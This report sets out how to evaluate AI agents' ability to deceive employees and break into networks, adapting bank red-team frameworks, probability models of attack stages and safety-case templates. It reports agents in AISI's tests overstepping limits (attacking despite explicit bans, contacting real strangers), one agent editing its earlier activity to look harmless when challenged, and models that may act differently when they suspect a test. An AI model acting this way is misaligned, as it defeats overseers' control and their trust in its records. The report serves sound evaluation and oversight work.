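Instructions to the agent help but are not enough, since Mythos 5 attacked in a few of AISI's simulated replays despite an explicit instruction not to. Evaluators should therefore back up each serious ban with a technical control. Blocking a forbidden network is fairly easy. Blocking forbidden words, such as a threat to an employee, is much harder because a person or another model has to check every message before delivery.

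The ECB wants human testers to keep some freedom to improvise, even with techniques outside their plan. An agent needs some of the same freedom, or the test will measure only how well it follows a script. But that freedom should apply to methods, not to the choice of targets. The agent could decide what to write to someone on the target list, as long as it obeyed the bans, but it could not add anyone to the list.

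The evaluation needs a separate rule for impersonating real people. An agent that copies a real manager's voice, rather than inventing a persona, uses the manager's identity as well as deceiving the target, so the manager should presumably agree first. Evaluators must also decide whether the agent may deny being an AI, a question that never arises with human testers.

### Network access and live monitoring

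AISI advises other evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and to limit in advance how far it could get. For a test with human targets, this could mean a relay that delivers messages only to people on the agreed list, and a stock of approved tools so that the agent does not need to download them from the open internet. Real attackers have no such limits, so a restricted agent may do slightly worse than an unrestricted one. That loss of realism seems acceptable if it prevents unplanned contact with strangers.

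To help distinguish a test from a real attack, the ECB expects TIBER-EU testers to tell the control team and the test manager beforehand, as far as possible, which domain names, email addresses and other technical traces they will use. An AI agent that opens new accounts during the test would defeat this rule, so evaluators should create the accounts themselves or have the software register each new one as it appears.

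Live monitoring has to check who receives each message as well as what it says, because a persuasive message that may be part of the test when sent to a participant is a breach when sent to a stranger. The monitor also needs records that the agent cannot alter. According to AISI, when someone publicly challenged the agent's code in July, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI reconstructed events by combining automated scans of the transcripts with expert reading, which is a good way to investigate but happens too late to protect anyone.

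AISI has announced monitoring of this kind, but it has not said publicly what share of forbidden actions a monitor must catch. For messages to people, that share would have to be very high, because nobody can take back a message once someone has read it.

### Leg-ups

A leg-up can hide a limit on the model's ability, so evaluators should report how far the agent got without help and report the later stages separately.

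Besides access and information, the log would need to cover anything else that makes the attack easier, even if nobody thinks of it as help. Evaluators may give an agent a finished profile of an employee, correct a mistake, restart the agent when it runs out of room for its history, or switch off the developer's filters. In Braunschweig, the university's spam filter let the researchers' emails through.

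A TIBER-EU test plan sets a deadline for each possible leg-up. An agent could use up its allotted text or money in hours, so evaluators may need to base the deadlines on the amount of text or money used instead of dates, and apply the same deadlines to every model.

CBEST offers another way to keep a test moving. If a firm repairs a weakness that its intelligence provider has found, the Bank of England lets the testers simulate that weakness later so that the disclosure does not put them at a disadvantage. AI evaluators could similarly simulate the access that a deceived employee would have given. They could then continue the evaluation without deceiving anyone, as long as they reported the human step as untested.

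### Unaware defenders, and an agent that may recognise the test

An AI evaluation that claims to cover detection needs defenders who do not know about the evaluation, unlike the IT staff in Lin and colleagues' university test. It also needs a control team member who can intercept the defenders' reports before someone calls the police.

Using human defenders limits the number of runs, because defenders who have dealt with ten similar attacks in a month will be ready for the next one. Irregular avoids this problem in CyScenarioBench by using automated monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. These tools can react the same way every time, but they cannot show whether a tired analyst would dismiss an alert.

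In an AI evaluation, the attacking agent may also work out that it is being tested. Human testers at a bank always know this, but it does not matter because the bank wants to see their skill. It matters for an AI agent if the evaluators want to know what the agent would do without permission. Several models in AISI's follow-up study suspected they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour.

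Evaluators could test an agent's skill separately from whether it deceives people without permission. To measure skill, they can tell the agent that the people involved have authorised the test and ask it to do its best within the rules. To test for unauthorised deception, they have to leave that choice to the agent and should use only simulated people. They should report which question each run addressed and whether the agent mentioned being tested.

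### When someone has to be in the building

An AI agent cannot walk into an office, so evaluators can state in the scope that physical premises are excluded, give the agent what a successful entry would have gained as a leg-up, or have a person act on the agent's instructions.

If a person acts for the agent, the evaluators have to decide how much that person may contribute. An experienced tester who improves on poor instructions without reporting it would make the agent look better than it is, but a person who follows every instruction literally could break the law or get hurt. The person should therefore be free to refuse anything unsafe or illegal, and should record each refusal and each decision they made in the agent's place.

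This person would need everything a human tester needs, including written permission from whoever controls the building. The arrests in Iowa show what can happen when that permission is in doubt. The person would also face legal risk for the agent's choices. The bank frameworks do not cover this arrangement, and none of the AI evaluations discussed so far has tried it.

Giving the agent a device already inside the building, as a leg-up, seems the best choice for most evaluations. This shows what the agent could do with the device without anyone having to enter the building, but it doesn't show that the agent could have arranged the entry.

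### Restoration, notification and debriefing

Besides the usual clean-up after a test, the ECB lists a procedure for safely restoring the firm's backups, which may contain tools from the test. An AI agent may also leave accounts, public messages and instructions for other AI systems, as the AISI agent did. Some could be on websites that belong to neither the host nor the evaluators, so the evaluators need a contact at each service the agent may use.

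If the agent reaches someone by mistake, that person should hear about it quickly. When AISI discovered that its agents had contacted GitHub users, it notified those users within about a week, which is reasonable for an unexpected incident. A planned evaluation should have the notices prepared in advance and a deadline for sending them.

Everyone the agent deliberately deceived should also get an explanation. TIBER-EU does not clearly guarantee this, but the American Psychological Association's code does for research participants. Under the code, psychologists should explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data. An early explanation could spoil later runs if participants talk to each other. Evaluators could avoid this by grouping people who know each other, then testing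 and debriefing each group together.

The findings also have to lead to repairs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks the problems, fixes them in order of risk and checks that the fixes do not cause new ones. A TIBER-EU test produces one remediation plan, for the firm, but an AI evaluation would need a second one for the developer, who might have to change the model or delay its release. TIBER-EU gives the firm eight weeks to submit its plan, but an AI developer has no equivalent deadline and may want to release the model sooner.

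### How three existing tests compare with the list

The table applies the requirements to AISI's runs of July 2026, to CyScenarioBench as Irregular describes it, and to the Braunschweig phishing experiment by Czybik and colleagues. None of the three was intended as a full-scope test, so a gap is not necessarily a fault. "Not stated" means the accounts discussed here do not give the information.

| Requirement | AISI, July 2026 | CyScenarioBench | Braunschweig experiment |
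|---|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight | Outside review planned after the incident | Not stated | Administration and staff committee approved it |
| Power to halt | Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scenarios from intelligence | Not stated | Built from real incidents | Not stated |
| Scope, flags and routes | Protected data as the flag; faulty instructions in some runs | Attack trees with several routes | A click on an emailed link |
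| Human targets | None planned; agents approached real people | Simulated employees | 7,741 real employees |
| Forbidden acts | No instruction against social engineering | Not stated | Not stated |
| Network limits and live monitoring | Open internet; no purpose-built monitoring | Simulated networks; limits and monitoring not stated | Models wrote emails and attacked no network |
| Logged help | Developers' filters off, as AISI disclosed | Not stated | Spam filter let the emails through, as the researchers disclosed |
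| Unaware defenders | Not stated | Automated tools that respond to the attacker | Staff expected an exercise within weeks |
| Physical presence | None | None described | None |
| Restoration and debriefing | Traces removed with GitHub's help; users notified | Not stated | Debriefing afterwards |

The Braunschweig experiment has the best arrangements for human targets, and CyScenarioBench comes closest to covering a whole attack. Combining them would still leave a gap, because the Braunschweig models only wrote emails and CyScenarioBench has no real people to protect. An agent that could talk to real employees and then act on a network would need the controls that AISI lacked in July, and those controls would have to be working before the agent sent its first message.

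## What could such a test show, and can the human step simply be assumed?

An evaluation with all of those controls would be slow and expensive, and it would mean deceiving people. Evaluators therefore need to know how much they would learn from it, and whether they could instead give the agent access to the network and test only what it does next.

### Multiplying the stages of an attack

An attack has to get in, through and out, so its chance of success is a product of three factors:

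P(success) = P(in) × P(through, given in) × P(out, given through)

The second factor is the chance that an attacker who has got in reaches the target system. The third is the chance that an attacker who has reached that system completes the attack.

In an invented example, an AI agent has a 0.2 chance of getting into a bank's network, a 0.5 chance of then reaching the payment system and a 0.8 chance of then making the transfer. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8 successes in 100 attacks. If the evaluators give it an account at the start as a leg-up, they measure only the last two steps, and its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Treating 0.4 as the chance of a complete attack would overestimate that chance fivefold.

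Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same structure with up to eight stages. They point out that the product follows from basic rules of probability and doesn't require the stages to be independent. But each factor has to describe attackers who passed the earlier stages, so giving the agent a leg-up can distort the later factors. An agent that talked its way in may have made an employee suspicious, which would make the next stage harder. Or it may have deceived an administrator and gained much more access than an ordinary account provides. If that access raised the second factor from 0.5 to 0.9, the rest of the attack would succeed 72% of the time instead of 40%.

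Entry is different because an attacker needs only one of several routes. Anterola and colleagues give the example of phishing and software vulnerabilities:

P(in) = 1 − (1 − P(phishing)) × (1 − P(exploit))

If phishing works 30% of the time, exploits work 10% of the time, and the two routes are independent, an agent that tries both gets in 37% of the time. A test without people would record 10%. Independence is doubtful, though, because a failed phishing attempt could alert the defenders, and a talkative employee could reveal which software to attack.

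Real attacks are also less orderly than the formula. According to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), attackers may skip steps, repeat stages or change tactics. An agent that cannot reach the payment system might go back and deceive a second employee. The formula can allow for this if each stage includes everything the agent tries, but a test that ends at the first setback will give too low a figure.

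The probability of each stage is hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues multiplied their estimates for the stages of a corporate network takeover and got a success probability of 0.084. On AISI's cyber range, Mythos Preview completed the same kind of attack in 6 of 10 attempts, a rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues call this sevenfold gap an open question. Part of it arises because the range grants entry at the start, while the stage estimates give entry a probability of 0.6. Removing that factor raises 0.084 to 0.14, which is still less than a quarter of 0.60. The range's lack of defenders may explain some of the rest, and the stage estimates come from a model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms.

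### Why an average click rate misleads

Phishing studies usually report average click rates, but an intruder may need to deceive only one person. If an agent approaches 50 employees and each independently has a 5% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least one is deceived is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Hearing that 95% of staff resist such messages may therefore reassure a manager even when an intruder is very likely to gain a first foothold.

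The average also doesn't show differences between people. If 45 of the 50 employees never fall for the deception and the other five each have a 50% chance, the average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success rises to about 97%. An agent that could identify those five would need only a few messages.

The 92% figure holds only if each employee's chance of falling for the message is independent of the others', but colleagues share a spam filter, training and procedures. Suppose the filter has a 50% chance of stopping the whole campaign, and each employee has a 10% chance of falling for a message that gets past it. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one employee is fooled drops to about 50%.

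Procedures can make staff respond even more alike. If a helpdesk's rules allow a password reset without proof of identity, most of its staff will probably grant one, and if the rules require proof, most will probably refuse. Fifty calls to the same helpdesk are therefore closer to one independent test than to 50.

Employees can also warn each other. Suppose the agent contacts people one at a time, each person who resists has a 10% chance of reporting the attempt, and a report ends the attack. The agent then has about a 34% chance of deceiving somebody before the first report.

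Sometimes the links between employees help the attacker instead. One employee may reveal details that make the next message more convincing, and a stolen account lets the agent write to colleagues as someone they know. Evaluators therefore have to observe how a group of colleagues responds over the course of an attack, because they cannot work out an organisation's resistance from individual click rates alone.

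### How little a few failures prove

An inability argument needs evidence that the model fails, and a few failures are weak evidence. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent tests, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
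|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

An agent that failed three times could still have a better than even chance of succeeding on the next attempt. Thirty failures are more informative, but the agent could still have a success rate of about 10%, which would be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of organisations.

Even careful researchers can infer too much from repeated failures. Anterola and colleagues put the success rates of several models on AISI's range below 5% because each model failed all of its 10 or 15 runs. Ten failures alone rule out only rates above about 26%. The models completed only 11 to 16 of the 32 steps on average, which supports a lower figure, but that inference depends on a judgement about how far they were from succeeding.

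One clean success is enough to show that an attack is possible. Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards should apply when a model's rate of completing the whole range is distinguishable from zero. Under their statistical method, a single completed run would be enough. They also want evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance and report a confidence interval for the success rate. For GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, the interval is about 3% to 56%.

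A failure also shows only what the agent could do with the resources it had. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Similarly, an agent that fails to deceive anyone in a week might succeed in a month.

### One bank at one time

A TLPT has at least three scenarios, but failures in all of them would not be independent results. The scenarios involve the same firm, the same defenders and usually the same testers, and an alert in one could put staff on guard for the next. The 63% bound is therefore too optimistic for a single TLPT, even if the result is applied only to the firm tested.

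Survey statisticians roughly correct for this problem by dividing the total number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts at each organisation and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same organisation. With 30 attempts spread evenly over three banks and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 30 attempts count as only about five and a half independent ones. If all of them failed, the upper bound would be about 42% instead of 10%. Adding banks would help more than adding attempts at the same banks, but it is much harder. The UK regulators drew their 2025 findings from 13 CBEST assessments, and if an AI agent had failed once at each of 13 firms, the upper bound would still be about 21%.

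Observations of AI agents are also not always independent. For example, most of the 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's July test came from one sustained effort.

The results of such a test can also go out of date. In Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, the security consultant Carl Hunt calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to use them alongside continuous internal testing. He also says that many of the weaknesses have persisted for years, so a test of a bank may stay relevant longer than his description suggests. A test of an AI model probably goes out of date faster, because developers release new versions every few months.

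The tested firm can learn a lot from one detailed attack, but the attack is weak evidence about a model in general. A bank with a well-run helpdesk and alert staff could stop an agent that would get into most other banks.

### Assuming that entry succeeds

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the attacker gets in. The Bank of England stresses the value of simulating malicious insiders and other attackers who start with high privileges in the foreword to its CBEST guide. This lets a firm test the controls inside its network, where defences may be less concentrated than at the perimeter. AISI also assumed entry when it directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, but it did so to measure the model rather than the network.

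For an inability argument, this assumption is cautious about entry because it sets P(in) to 1. In the invented example, it gives 0.4 when the true figure is 0.08. *Safety cases for frontier AI* breaks an inability argument down into capability "red lines" that the AI system must not cross, and one of these could be reaching a payment system from an ordinary employee's account. If an agent failed to do that in 300 independent runs, which evaluators could conduct without deceiving anybody, its skill at phishing for such accounts would hardly affect the risk to the payment system.

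The assumption is most useful when the agent fails. With entry assumed, Mythos Preview succeeds about 60% of the time on AISI's range, so the result cannot support a claim of inability. The developer would then have to either rely on safeguards or show that the model rarely gets in, which requires some test of deception. The range also doesn't penalize the model for setting off alerts, which makes a failure there more convincing and a success less convincing.

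A larger problem is that an intruder can still depend on other people's decisions after entry. An intruder who already has an ordinary account may call the helpdesk to get one with more access. In AISI's July test, the agent needed a maintainer to approve its malicious code, and the human reviewer refused. At a bank, a second employee may have to approve a large transfer. Giving the agent an account at the start does not test any of these decisions.

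Leaving people out of the later stages can bias the result in either direction. A range without an approver for the final transfer is too easy, while a range without a helpdesk may be too hard for an agent that is better at persuasion than at hacking. Suppose that, in the invented example, calling the helpdesk would save half of the attempts that stall on the way to the payment system. The second factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of success after entry from 0.4 to 0.6. A test without the helpdesk would therefore underestimate the chance of success, even though it was meant to err on the side of caution.

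Evaluators could extend the assumption to everyone the agent might approach, so that the helpdesk resets any password on request and the approver accepts every change. This would make the test conservative again, but it would leave so few obstacles that almost any capable model might succeed. Granting one human decision at a time and reporting each result separately would be more informative. If the agent succeeds only when the helpdesk cooperates, evaluators know they need to measure how well it can deceive the helpdesk.

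### Are human targets necessary?

The ECB makes the best case for testing real people, although it is writing about banks, not AI models. It argues that a red-team test can reveal weaknesses in people, processes and technology, and at the points where they meet. An employee who doubts a caller may ask a colleague, check a procedure or give in because the queue is long, and nobody has shown that a simulation reproduces these reactions.

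The main objection is that evaluators cannot run enough of these tests. The Braunschweig experiment reached 7,741 employees, but each person only had to respond to an email. A complete intrusion takes weeks, leaves the staff more alert, and raises the problems of consent already described. Testing real people gives the most realistic evidence, but it can cover very few organisations.

Rodriguez and colleagues favour simulated environments with user behaviour, incomplete information and defences that respond to the attacker. They want to measure how often the AI succeeds, how long it takes and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. Simulated people suit these measurements well because an evaluator can run the same conversation 300 times and change one condition at a time. Irregular already uses simulated employees in CyScenarioBench.

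Running many simulated attacks reduces only the uncertainty about how an agent performs in the simulation. If an agent failed against simulated employees in all of 300 independent runs, its success rate against them would probably be below 1%. Its success rate against real employees could still be 10% if the designer had made the simulated ones too suspicious. To check for this, evaluators need some results from real people, though not necessarily from a complete attack.

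Another approach is to measure persuasion separately and combine it with the technical results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models that divide attacks into ATT&CK steps. They estimated the chance of success at each step without AI, then how it would change for an AI system with a given benchmark score. Nine security experts made these estimates for one risk model, and language models simulating experts helped produce them at scale. The researchers combined the estimates using repeated random draws, so the result reflected the uncertainty at each step.

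*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes something similar with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, and identifies social engineering as one of the most important areas to study this way. This approach lets evaluators use the best method for each part. They can test an agent's persuasiveness on volunteers and use a cyber range to see what it does with the access. Murray and colleagues add that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

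Multiplying success rates from separate tests can give the wrong overall chance, because the kind of employee who is deceived affects the next stage. Suppose a study of volunteers gives a 0.2 chance of getting in, and a test on a cyber range gives a 0.5 chance of completing the next stage from an ordinary account. The chance of completing both would be 0.1. If the employees who fall for the deception mostly have restricted accounts, the chance at the second stage might be only 0.1, which would lower the combined chance to 0.02. If they are mostly administrators, the original estimate would be too low. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages.

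Combining separate results also requires a measurement of persuasion. Murray and colleagues used two technical benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate AI's effect on every part of an attack. According to Anterola and colleagues, at least two of the nine scenarios involve phishing or other social engineering. The human experts gave estimates only for a ransomware scenario, so in the phishing scenarios, language models simulating experts had to infer an AI system's skill at persuading people from its skill with software. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems wise.

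AISI's ranges are the clearest example of assuming the human step. This approach is cheap, repeatable and harmless, and it gives a useful upper limit when the model fails after entry. The objection is that it does not measure deception, whether at the helpdesk or in attacks that need no further intrusion.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage, about half of it from phishing, account takeovers and business email scams. If the model had never completed the range, their estimate would fall only to about $50 billion. The shares of damage are the researchers' assumptions, fitted to a global total, so they are not evidence of where the harm occurs. But they suggest that a model could fail every run on a range and still be dangerous.

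All four approaches measure only capability, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider an incomplete guide to risk. An agent with a 0.08 chance of success per attempt will break into about 800 organisations in 10,000 attempts. A criminal group with a 0.4 chance per attempt will break into about 20 in 50 attempts. A low success rate is not very reassuring if attempts are cheap, so evaluators should report the cost of each attempt along with the rate.

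### Where a human step would enter a safety case

In the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, a developer who breaks a claim into narrower ones must also argue that these adequately support the broader claim. The template lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. The table compares their worked example with a version that includes deception. The entries in the last column are suggestions, not part of the template.

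| Part of the argument | Worked example | With a human step |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Conventional attacks, which developers test for, and novel ones, which they monitor for after release | Deceiving a helpdesk is conventional; a long campaign by many coordinated AI personas might be novel |
| Risk model | A non-expert finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure | A non-expert uses the model to deceive a bank's staff and get into its network |
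| Proxy tasks | Two sets of CTF tasks | Conversations with simulated employees or recruited participants, followed by tasks that use the access gained |
| Threshold | Scores of people at different skill levels | Results of people with different experience of social engineering, against the same targets |
| Evaluation | Automated runs with human oversight | The same, with a record of whether the model failed or refused |

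Deception first matters when the developer chooses risk models. The developer has to justify that choice, and Goemans and colleagues suggest having outside experts check it. A reviewer could point out that Verizon and Mandiant attribute roughly a fifth of intrusions to direct deception. A developer who still left deception out would need a reason, such as evidence that the model is worse at deception than at the tasks the developer did test.

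The proxy tasks may also be inadequate. The developer can argue that CTF puzzles resemble the steps of a real attack or predict success in one. For simulated employees, the developer would need a comparison with real people. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly. Leaving out conversation could likewise understate a language model's ability, even if nobody intended it.

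They list interaction effects as another defeater, because scores on separate tasks may not add up to a model's full ability. This applies strongly to deception. A model might be mediocre at both persuasion and hacking, but use a small detail from an employee to choose the right exploit. Separate tasks for each skill would miss this, so at least some tasks have to include both steps.

Setting the threshold requires human attackers as well as human targets. Goemans and colleagues would ideally test people at each skill level, but note that study participants may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. The Braunschweig experiment had only one human expert, so it cannot show what a typical novice or professional could achieve.

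The developer must also show that the evaluators drew out the model's best performance. A model that refuses to deceive people may still be able to, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal. Goemans and colleagues recommend further training on examples of success as one way to reveal hidden ability. For deception, this could mean training a version of the model to manipulate people, which the developer would then have to keep secure.

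A developer can instead use a risk model in which the attacker already has an employee's account. The developer then doesn't have to make any claim about phishing for that account, but does have to claim that no later step depends on deceiving someone. A helpdesk that resets passwords would be an obvious reason to doubt that claim. The developer could test the helpdesk step or assume that it succeeds too.

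Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and set no numerical limit on risk because current methods could not support one. They suggest that future work could give each claim a probability and carry it through the argument. If a case rests on five claims and the developer is 90% confident in each, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%, assuming the doubts are independent. Adding a sixth claim about deception, with the same confidence, would lower this to about 53%. Leaving that claim out would keep the number higher without making the model safer.
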